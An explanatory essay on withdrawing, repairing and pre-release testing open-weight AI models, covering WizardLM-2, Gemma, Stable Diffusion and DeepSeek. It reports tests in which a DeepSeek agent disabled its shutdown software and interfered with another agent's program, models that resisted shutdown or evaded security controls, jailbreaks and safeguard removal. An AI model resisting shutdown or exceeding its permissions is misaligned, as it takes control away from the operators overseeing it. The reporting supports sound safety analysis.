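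The risk was probably low. Nobody had found a specific danger in WizardLM-2, and OctoAI describes the larger version as a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI that anyone could already download and fine-tune. But if the missed test would have revealed something serious, Microsoft could hardly have acted much faster than it did, and copies would still have spread before it withdrew the model.

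### Gemma: one way in closed, others left open

Google's withdrawal of Gemma in 2025 was narrower. Gemma is a family of open-weight language models that developers could also try on Google's AI Studio website. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, found that Gemma had answered a question about her with false allegations of sexual misconduct and links to nonexistent news articles. She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about similar fabrications concerning herself and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck.

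Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on Friday 31 October. A few hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, found the company vague about its reasons but thought the letter had prompted the decision. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

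Closing the page where people could type questions to Gemma was a fair response if the problem was that ordinary people were treating a developers' tool as a source of facts. But it did not make the model more truthful. A program using Gemma through the API could still get the same kind of false claims and pass them on to the public, and so could anyone running a downloaded copy. Google could have closed or filtered the API and chose to keep it available, but it had no control over the downloaded copies.

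On 21 November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced a second letter and accused Google of failing to respond meaningfully to her concerns (*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*).

### What each withdrawal ended

| Model | Who acted, and how fast | Access that ended | Access that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, about eight months after the Stanford findings | Runway's own download page | Unofficial copies on the same hub, derivatives, applications and local copies |
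| LLaMA | Meta, whose main notice to GitHub came about two and a half weeks after the leak | 403 linked projects on GitHub | BitTorrent and local copies |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft, within hours of release | The official pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | New uploads to both sites, at least one commercial host and local copies |
| Gemma | Google, within hours of the senator's letter | Use through AI Studio | The API and local copies |

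Nobody has published the figures needed to express the third column as a percentage. Google presumably knows how many Gemma requests came through AI Studio and how many through the API, but it cannot count how often people use downloaded copies.

Withdrawing WizardLM-2 quickly did not stop copies from surviving, but it may have limited what people built on the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when Runway removed it, which gave programmers time to build it into applications and users time to make and share derivatives. Someone who had spent months adapting 1.5 had much more to lose by giving it up than someone who had just downloaded WizardLM-2. An early withdrawal is therefore likely to meet less resistance, even if some copies always survive.

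### The case for withdrawing a model anyway

Most people who want a model take the most obvious copy. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models on its site, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. GitHub made a related argument in a comment that the NTIA quotes: "Even for content posted publicly on the internet, the default state is obscurity." People find a model because platforms help them find it. On this view, a hub that removes the best-known copy and keeps new uploads from replacing it might end much of the model's use without eliminating every file.

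A little direct evidence that the inconvenience matters comes from the filtered models, Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1. Stability AI's pages for them later disappeared from Hugging Face too, for reasons that users there could not establish. In the forum discussion *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, people who missed the model asked how to get it back. Another user pointed them to unofficial copies, but some wanted a version they could use online, and one was willing to pay for hosting but did not know how to arrange it. These people were without the model, although its weights were still easy to download, until a volunteer built a working online version and posted the link.

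A handful of forum posts cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that withdrawal works best against people who lack technical skill and have nobody to help them. Such people would include some who do real harm with image generators. O'Brien and Hadero describe schools' alarm over tools that turn social-media photographs of clothed teenagers into nudes. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may well give up if the first few searches fail. Organised groups of abusers are less likely to give up, since members can pass the weights and instructions to one another.

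Withdrawal might also influence companies, which have customers, assets and a reputation to lose. A company that kept using a model after its maker had withdrawn it over a stated danger would struggle to defend itself if the harm occurred. Thorn makes a similar case in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, urging developers and hosting sites to remove such models. Evidence from the four withdrawals is discouraging, though. OctoAI kept serving WizardLM-2, and the makers of ComfyUI put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on the hub. Neither had much reason to hesitate, because Microsoft had reported only a missed test and Runway had presented its removal as housekeeping. A blunt public warning, which neither Microsoft nor Runway issued, might have had more effect.

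Withdrawing a model inconveniences some people who have done nothing wrong. One user was trying to run the code from a research paper and found that the page for Stable Diffusion 2 was missing. That inconvenience seems justified when it makes a model with a serious fault harder to get, provided that researchers can still obtain a copy on request. It would be harder to justify if the developer had merely grown tired of maintaining the model.

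The main weakness of Runway's withdrawal was that anyone could upload the same file again. Technology companies already share "hashes", short codes computed from known abuse images, so that each can recognise and block them. In December 2023, Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's director of data science, proposed doing the same for misused models and said that nobody was yet doing it. A shared list of hashes would have caught Comfy-Org's main file, because it is identical to the original. It might have missed the second file on the same page, which contains the same model at lower numerical precision. Ordinary hashes change completely when any part of a file changes, whereas some of the codes used for images still match after small alterations. To block altered copies, hubs would need a similar way to recognise weights that someone has compressed or fine-tuned.

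## DeepSeek: national blocks, rival repairs and a known shutdown fault

In early 2025, privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just released the model R1. They objected to how the company handled personal data, and their measures applied to its chatbot app and website. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and neither regulator tried to stop anyone from running a downloaded copy. Later that year, DeepSeek and two outside groups released revised versions of R1. One outside group removed political censorship from the model, while the other added more. People who already had R1 could choose whether to install either group's version.

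### Italy's order against the chatbot

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. In a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced an investigation.

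The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek's two companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service", with immediate effect. The Garante had found that the privacy policy existed only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored users' data in China without the safeguards that EU law requires, and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

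The Garante did not mention the downloadable weights, and it had little reason to. The fault that worried it was in DeepSeek's own service. When someone runs R1 on a personal computer, the prompts stay there and DeepSeek receives nothing. An Italian firm that hosted R1 for its customers would handle their data itself and have the same legal duties to them, but the Garante could deal with that firm directly.

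The order was not very effective even against the service. The app had already gone from Italian app stores, but on the day of the order the website was still working and registered users could still log in. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that a year later the ban was still in force and DeepSeek was still operating around the world. The company had made some concessions by then. It added European terms to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointed an EU representative on 28 May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to.

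Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores or make its handling of data lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Her reports were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their stores.

DeepSeek controlled its service completely and could have shut it to Italians or Germans at any time. Regulators had difficulty because the company was in China and did not seem to care much about the European market. The US government got Fable 5 switched off with one letter, because Anthropic is an American company and could not ignore it. So when a developer holds the only copies of a model, a regulator can get it withdrawn or repaired only if the developer is willing to obey or has something to lose by refusing.

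### South Korea's suspension of new downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) got much further by negotiating. It had to email its first questions because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. On 31 January DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched its service worldwide, something it never admitted to the Europeans.

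On the evening of Saturday 15 February, DeepSeek removed its app from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores. Christakis and Raj describe this as a voluntary step that the PIPC had recommended. The PIPC's vice-chairperson, Choi Jang-hyuk, said the app would stay out of the stores while officials examined the company's data practices (Fortune, 2025). The service was to resume once DeepSeek had made it comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

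The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the pause stopped new installations but did not affect people who already had the app on their phones or used DeepSeek on a personal computer. It cites an estimate that about 1.2 million people in South Korea had used DeepSeek on their smartphones in one week of January. The head of the PIPC's investigation division could only advise existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

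The PIPC found that DeepSeek had been sending personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. It also wrote a privacy policy in Korean, started checking users' ages, and let them keep their prompts out of its training data. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension, and the PIPC posted its findings in English two days later. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

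When DeepSeek stopped the transfers, it protected all its Korean users at once, including those who had ignored the advice to delete the app. It could do this because the data passed through its own machines.

The PIPC did not object to the weights. While the app was suspended, the commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, told Asia Business Daily that companies' use of open-source AI models was "something to be encouraged", and the newspaper named DeepSeek's model as a leading example. This is consistent with the suspension, because a Korean company worried about sending its documents to China could download R1 and run it in Seoul instead.

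Many governments also banned DeepSeek from their own devices. Christakis and Raj list the US Defense Department, NASA, Australia, Taiwan and Japan, among others. Such a ban can also cover downloaded copies, because an agency decides what its staff may run on its computers, but it doesn't affect anyone outside the agency.

It is hard to say how much the official measures reduced use of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj think the measures kept its market share low in the West, but users there had ChatGPT and other well-known services to choose from, so DeepSeek might have struggled even without bans. Christakis and Raj also report that downloads rose by 960% worldwide in the nine months after R1's release, and they cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia.

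### Three revised versions of R1

A fault in the weights is present in every copy of the file. Many people thought R1 had such a fault, but they disagreed about what it was. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, mentions an American report of April 2025 which found that DeepSeek's model suppressed more than 85% of responses about human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The American search company Perplexity considered this censorship the fault, so it trained R1 further to remove it and called the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence.

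The Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University thought that R1 refused too few requests. In September 2025 they presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version they had trained not to produce "politically sensitive content", toxic speech or incitement to break the law. It was meant to satisfy Chinese regulators, who check models by asking about politically sensitive subjects, including President Xi Jinping. DeepSeek does not seem to have taken part.

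DeepSeek had meanwhile made its own update, R1-0528, named for its date, 28 May 2025. The company could move everyone who used its chatbot to the new version, but people who had downloaded R1 in January kept the January weights until they downloaded the new ones.

Jackson reports that R1-Safe blocked nearly 100% of attempts involving 14 common kinds of threat, but only a little over 40% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by asking it to play a role or by putting the request in code. A user who made a moderate effort could probably still get forbidden answers more often than not. R1-Safe scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and imagining alternatives to real facts. These figures seem to come from the makers. If they are right, a user would lose very little capability by switching.

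That would make R1-Safe an easier repair to accept than Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose users lost artists' styles along with the pornography. But a person in Taiwan who wants to discuss Taiwanese politics would have no reason to install R1-Safe, even if it does well at mathematics, and a Chinese company that must pass an official review would have no use for R1 1776. Neither Perplexity nor Huawei can stop either group from keeping the original model.

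This freedom is one of the better arguments for open weights. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private, the Chinese government could have had its content rules applied to every user in the world, and Perplexity would have had nothing to retrain. OpenAI did little harm by deciding for everybody about GPT-4o, because hardly anyone wanted to keep the sycophantic version. But with R1, one group regarded the other's repair as a fault, so a single custodian would have had to impose one view on both.

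Most people with a copy of R1, though, could not retrain it themselves. The full model has 671 billion weights, and retraining it takes many chips and a team that knows how to use them. Most can only choose between versions that DeepSeek, Perplexity, Huawei or someone else has produced. That is still more choice than users of a hosted model have, but people with a copy depend on others to find a fault and train it away.

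Users can refuse a repair for a dangerous bug, which nobody would defend, as easily as one for political censorship. They may also go without the repair because they have never heard of it.

### Fangcun's shutdown tests

A later DeepSeek model has a fault of that sort. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations to see whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

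In 39% of tests that warned the model of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure dropped to 2%. The researchers concluded that, after a bare warning, the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

The fault concerns corrigibility, a model's tendency to accept correction or shutdown from people entitled to order it. It also complicates the idea that whoever holds a copy of a model fully controls it. Holders can always turn off the machine, but a company running hundreds of agents overnight relies on software to stop the ones that go wrong, and the model disabled this kind of software.

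Fangcun had no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so there is little reason to doubt its independence. It found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the model might behave better or worse in ordinary use. The news reports do not give the number of runs behind each percentage. A gap between 39% and 2% is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few runs, but the exact figures may be imprecise.

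The dates are also a little odd, because Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version only on 17 October. Perhaps Fangcun spent the first two weeks testing older models, since it says V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including those with explicit permission to shut the model down. Geo News (2026) carried the same Reuters report on 27 October, two days after the tests ended, so other researchers had had little time to repeat them.

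The remedy that worked in the tests was an instruction, so nobody has to retrain the model or download a new file. DeepSeek could add the instruction to every request on its own service, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the first night. The Reuters report does not make clear whether DeepSeek has published the weights of this version. If it has, everyone who runs a copy must learn of the problem and add the instruction, because DeepSeek cannot do it for them.

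The maker of a derivative can add an instruction without rebuilding anything, which is an advantage over repaired weights. The instruction might work less well in a derivative, because fine-tuning can change how closely a model follows instructions. Even the original model did not always obey. In another of Fangcun's tests, a long-running task, it stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with that program.

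### The arithmetic of an opt-in fix

In an invented example, people hold 1,000,000 copies of an open-weight model and 200,000 copies of its derivatives. The developer finds a fault and publishes repaired weights. Users update 60% of the original copies, leaving 400,000 with the fault. The makers of derivatives have to redo their own work on top of the new weights, so they rebuild only 10% of the derivative copies, leaving 180,000 with the fault. In total, 580,000 of the 1,200,000 copies, or about 48%, keep the fault.

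If C is the number of original copies, u the share that users update, D the number of derivatives and r the share that their makers rebuild, then

faulty share = [C × (1 − u) + D × (1 − r)] ÷ (C + D).

Better publicity might raise u from 60% to 90%, which would cut the faulty share to 23%. But even if every holder of the original updated, the 180,000 derivatives, 15% of the total, would still have the fault. To get below 15%, somebody has to persuade the makers of derivatives to repair them, and they may have lost interest in a model they uploaded a year ago.

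The same reasoning applies to the shutdown fault. Suppose operators add Fangcun's instruction to 60% of copies, all copies receive the same number of shutdown warnings, and they behave as the model did in the tests. Copies with the instruction would disable the shutdown software 2% of the time and the others 39% of the time, for an average of about 17%. That is less than half the rate with no instruction, but more than eight times the rate if every copy had it.

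Counting copies can make the problem look worse than it is. A copy used once a month on a laptop counts as much as one that answers millions of requests in a data centre. If the few companies that host a popular model all install a repair, most of its users may be safe even though most copies still have the fault. For accidental faults, weighting each copy by its use would therefore be better.

With deliberate misuse, the average is misleading in the other direction. Suppose the fault makes the model help people break into computer systems, and 1,000 of the 1,200,000 copies belong to people who want that help. They will not install the repair, so when the update campaign has cut the share of faulty copies from 100% to 48%, they still have 1,000 faulty copies. Even if the campaign repaired 99.9% of all copies, the remaining 1,200 could include all 1,000 of theirs.

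The repair would still stop an ordinary user's copy from helping with an attack by mistake, and it would protect a business whose customers tried to abuse its chatbot. It might also stop people who act on impulse and have only the repaired version. But it would not stop a person who deliberately keeps the old file, so the developer's best chance to limit what that person can do is before release, the stage covered by DeepSeek's December 2026 policy.

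### Evidence on how many people update

The 60% and 10% in the example are guesses, and download counts cannot replace them with measured rates. Hugging Face can count how often people download the repaired file, but not how many of them delete the old one. One engineer may also download the file once and install it on a thousand machines. Derivatives are even harder to track because so many models on the hub don't document which model they were built from, and their pages often don't show whether they need the repair. Measuring the rates properly would require the software that runs the models to report which version it is using, but many people run a model at home to keep their use private.

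Fangcun says that V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). So a new version can become popular within days when it is hosted and people need only send their requests to it. But the figure doesn't show what share of DeepSeek's users left older versions, and some may have moved only because a provider switched them. It is even weaker evidence about people who keep a model file on their own disk.

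The figures for Stable Diffusion are the closest thing to evidence about downloaded models, and they are discouraging. More than three years after the filtered version 2.0 came out, people and programs were still downloading version 1.5 in large numbers. But Stable Diffusion may be an extreme case, because the repair removed things that many users wanted. Users would lose almost nothing by accepting a fix for the shutdown fault, so more of them would probably accept it if they heard about it.

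### The attacks that CrowdStrike reported

In October 2026, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The journalists Ding and Anderson mentioned the finding a month later in an article on how Chinese developers were making their models less able to help with cyberattacks.

Their article does not specify whether the hackers ran their own copies. They write that open-weight models attract hackers, who can run them locally and change their settings, and that DeepSeek's models have been particularly popular. This general observation makes it plausible that at least some of the attackers had the weights, but the attackers could also have used DeepSeek's own service or bought access from another host.

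If the attackers used the model through DeepSeek or another host, that company could have closed their accounts, though this might not have stopped them for long if they could download the weights and carry on. If they were already running the model on their own machines, no company could have cut them off.

The number of countries shows how widely the attackers operated, but not how many attacks succeeded or how much the model contributed. Some of these attacks might have happened without it, since hackers broke into computer systems long before they had language models. Keeping a model under one company's control does not rule out attacks either. Ding and Anderson also recall that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their most capable models, which they keep on machines they control, had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites.

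## gpt-oss and DeepSeek's 2026 policy: safety decisions made before release

A developer that cannot recall a model has to do most of its safety work before release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on dangerous biology and compared its performance with that of other models. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of not releasing the weights of a model as capable as the world's best unless it has documented a margin of safety. In both cases the company itself decides whether a release is safe enough.

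### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

One of OpenAI's tests covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that laboratory workers learn by experience and seldom write down, and troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need both.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

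A new model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 shows how capable gpt-oss was but does not measure this risk, because OpenAI could supervise how people used o3 but not what they did with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are better comparisons because anyone could already download them. If an attacker could get equally good help from R1-0528, the release of gpt-oss would give him little new.

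gpt-oss might still help an attacker. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded in its report that releasing the model could add new biological risks. OpenAI released it anyway, so it evidently considered the added risk small enough to accept. Similar scores are also less reassuring than they look, because two models can reach the same score by getting different questions right. An attacker with both models would then know more than an attacker with only one.

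### Testing for a hostile owner

A developer can reasonably test a hosted model with its safeguards in place, because outsiders can only use it that way. The same test of an open-weight model can badly mislead the developer, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous question in the test might still be able to answer them all once its safeguards are removed. The developer therefore needs to find out what the model could do after someone has worked to make it dangerous.

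OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss resisted tampering, but Zhang does not make clear whether the 1.2-point gap is for the released model or an altered version. If OpenAI measured the released version, a hostile owner might get more out of the model than the score suggests.

Even when developers test an altered model, the result depends on who altered it. Zhang argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they describe the attacker they have in mind before testing begins, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A result that holds for an amateur working alone for a weekend may not hold for a well-funded group working for a year. A developer that calls its estimate a worst case has to put at least as much effort into altering the model as the most capable attacker would.

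Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Anthropic ran into this problem the same month when, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts Opus 4.6, it can still add filters if worse evidence turns up, but a company with the same doubts about an open-weight model has to resolve or accept them before release.

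### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that a hostile owner has none to unlock. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens of text. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from that text before training starts. Safeguards added later only train the model to withhold knowledge it already has. If filtering works, the model lacks that knowledge, and an owner who wants to add it has to find the material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is a good reason to filter at the start.

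They describe a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien, one of their co-authors, and others. The team filtered its training data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering significantly reduced what the model knew about biological threats, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Suppose, for example, that a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous documents but wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95% of what it removes is harmless, and 50 dangerous documents still get through. A stricter filter would catch some of those 50 but would also remove more ordinary biology.

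Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering gives lasting protection when the developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It does much less to prevent toxic language or keep a model refusing harmful requests, and it has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. Nobody yet knows how well it could limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

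A model may also derive dangerous information from harmless training material. Image models can produce abuse imagery this way, but Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models can do the same.

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of how a developer filters make a large difference, but they cannot say which ones matter because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. The result therefore does not refute the O'Brien experiment, but it does mean that a developer cannot expect anyone to treat a model as safe just because it says it filtered the data. The developer has to test the finished model, and if the filter failed, it may have to train the model again from scratch.

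### Making harmful alteration expensive

A developer may also use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make harmful changes to a model require more data, skill and computing time. In one version, the training program simulates attempts to make the model dangerous and adjusts the weights so that these attempts are less effective.

Enough effort can still undo any safeguard, but making that more expensive could help a lot. If tamper-resistant training had raised the cost of undoing Llama 2's safety training from less than $200 to $20,000, most people who wanted a harmful chatbot for amusement would have given up, though a government weapons programme could easily have paid.

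Only one person has to pay to make a harmful version, because that person can then share it with large numbers of users, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who could never afford $20,000 can download it for free. The developer therefore has to deter the richest or most determined person willing to upload the altered model, and deterring the average user achieves little if that person goes ahead. Hubs can help by removing such uploads, though the record of withdrawn models suggests that some copies would survive.

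Filtering and tamper-resistant training may work best together. Filtering keeps some knowledge out of the model, and tamper-resistant training makes that knowledge harder to add later. Neither protects against older models released without them, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In the same document, DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep releasing open weights.

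*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the rules. Before a release, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and gives it a level in each of the four areas. A model could therefore be at the lowest level for biology and the highest for cyberattacks.

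| Level | How the new model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without the online filters and approval from an internal committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
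| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

The frontier here means the most capable models that companies offer through controlled services. A red line is an outcome DeepSeek would consider unacceptable, and the margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after all safeguards. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

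At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer safeguards that keep working after release, which is sensible because the filters on its website and API are not included with the weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that, for the same reason, DeepSeek runs tests without those filters on every model it plans to release openly. 程 and the technology site IT之家 mention the test only as a condition at L2. If they are right, DeepSeek could release an L1 model without having tested it in the form most downloaders will run.

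刘 also reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. This distinction is important for a hosted model, but it is less reassuring when DeepSeek publishes the weights, because a hostile owner can change a model's tendencies and will care mainly about its abilities. The distinction still matters for ordinary users, who want a model that behaves well by default.

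### A standard that moves with other models

DeepSeek's levels are based on the same reasoning about marginal risk as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with R1-0528 and Kimi K2. When people can already download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody. But this standard loosens as other models improve.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the frontier is at 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If DeepSeek approves and publishes it, the company's next model can score 68 and count as L1, which has much lighter requirements. A model that scored 82 would be at L3 and might stay private, but it would drop to L2 when other companies' hosted models reached 90, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The policy may therefore delay the release of some powerful models more than prevent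 it.

There are two checks on this. Models at L2 and L3, but not L1, need a red-line analysis, which is meant to measure the harm a model could do rather than its rank. DeepSeek also says it will record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, so a long series of small additions should at least show up in its records.

Ranking models in this way works better for misuse than for accidents and loss of control. An attacker can pick the most useful model available, so a weaker one adds little to what he can do. Accidents and loss of control depend on how the model itself behaves in use, so a company whose AI agent refuses to shut down has the same problem even if a rival's agent is worse. DeepSeek's question about tendencies covers some of this, but a model could have a serious fault of this sort and still be at L1 because it is not especially capable.

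Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. The framework comes from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The shutdown fault that Fangcun found in a DeepSeek model gives some reason to doubt their claim, because although open release does not cause such a fault, it leaves every holder to repair their own copy. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with other faults. They also recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since a developer has fewer ways to reduce the danger later. DeepSeek's extra conditions at L2 and L3 take a similar approach.

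### Who judges the margin

DeepSeek decides for itself how large a margin of safety is enough. The committee that supervises the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. 刘 reports that they come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Several members therefore work for teams with an interest in releasing the model. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks this is necessary.

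Employees may well be the right people to do much of this work, since they know the model best. But 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin. Outsiders cannot check a margin that DeepSeek records only internally. DeepSeek does promise to publish with each model a summary of the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and its reasons for the release. The usefulness of these documents will depend on how detailed they are.

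DeepSeek has already commissioned one outside evaluation on unusually good terms. It asked Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model and promised not to review, change or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Concordia found that the August version was considerably safer than the April one, and that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. It also found that V4 Pro had sometimes resisted being shut down. Because that result is unfavorable to DeepSeek, it makes the promise more credible.

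Concordia also warned that the improvements rested on safeguards that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could get around. This finding would have mattered more than the improvement since April in a decision about whether to publish the weights, but the evaluation appeared in late November, about three months after DeepSeek launched the August version. Outside evaluators can affect an open-weight release only if they finish before it, and DeepSeek's policy, as the press describes it, does not require any outside test.

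### Staged release

A developer can postpone the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by staging the release. It first gives people limited access, for instance through its own API, and publishes the weights only after seeing how they use the model. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or reconsider the release while it still controls every copy.

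Public use of GPT-4o soon exposed sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed, which suggests that a trial period could catch such flaws. If OpenAI had planned to publish the weights a month later, it could have repaired them first. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers only three days before it released the weights. Three days is probably too short for outside researchers to test a model carefully, and Z.ai may not have intended the gap for that.

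How long to wait depends on what the delay costs and on what it is likely to reveal. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, q the chance that a trial would expose it, and H the extra harm if people discover the fault only after the weights are out. Let B be the benefit that the public loses for each month of delay, and k the number of months. A trial is worthwhile if

p × q × H > k × B.

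With p at 5%, q at 60% and H at 300 units of harm, the trial prevents 9 units of harm on average. If each month of delay does the equivalent of 2 units of harm, a three-month trial does 6 and is worth running. But q might fall to 20% if the danger appears only after a hostile owner alters the weights, which API users cannot do. The trial would then prevent only 3 units of harm, and the developer would do better to spend its time on worst-case tests.

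Release has real benefits, so a cautious developer should not set B at zero. Casper and colleagues note that R1's release let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues add that people can run open-weight models where sensitive data must stay on site, and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. But Tse and colleagues also observe that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never close an open-weight model again. A developer can therefore correct an overly cautious delay but not a premature release.

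### Faults and uses that appear later

A decision to publish the weights has to remain right for as long as people run the model, but the developer makes it with the evidence available at the time, some of which goes out of date. A model that could do little harm by itself may become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools or finds a better way to modify it. Tse and colleagues make the general point that a change in where and how people use a model can change its risk even if its abilities stay the same.

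A model can also become safer over time. Defenders may repair the software weaknesses it was good at finding, and newer models may help them find others. An old model whose hacking skills were alarming at release could be nearly harmless three years later. Society's ability to cope is one of four factors Tse and colleagues use to set limits, and a developer has to guess from little evidence how that ability will change.

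DeepSeek's policy says that after a release, the company will follow public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems from outside. When it learns of a fault, it can warn users and avoid the same mistake in its next model, but people who have already downloaded the model will have to choose to install any repair.

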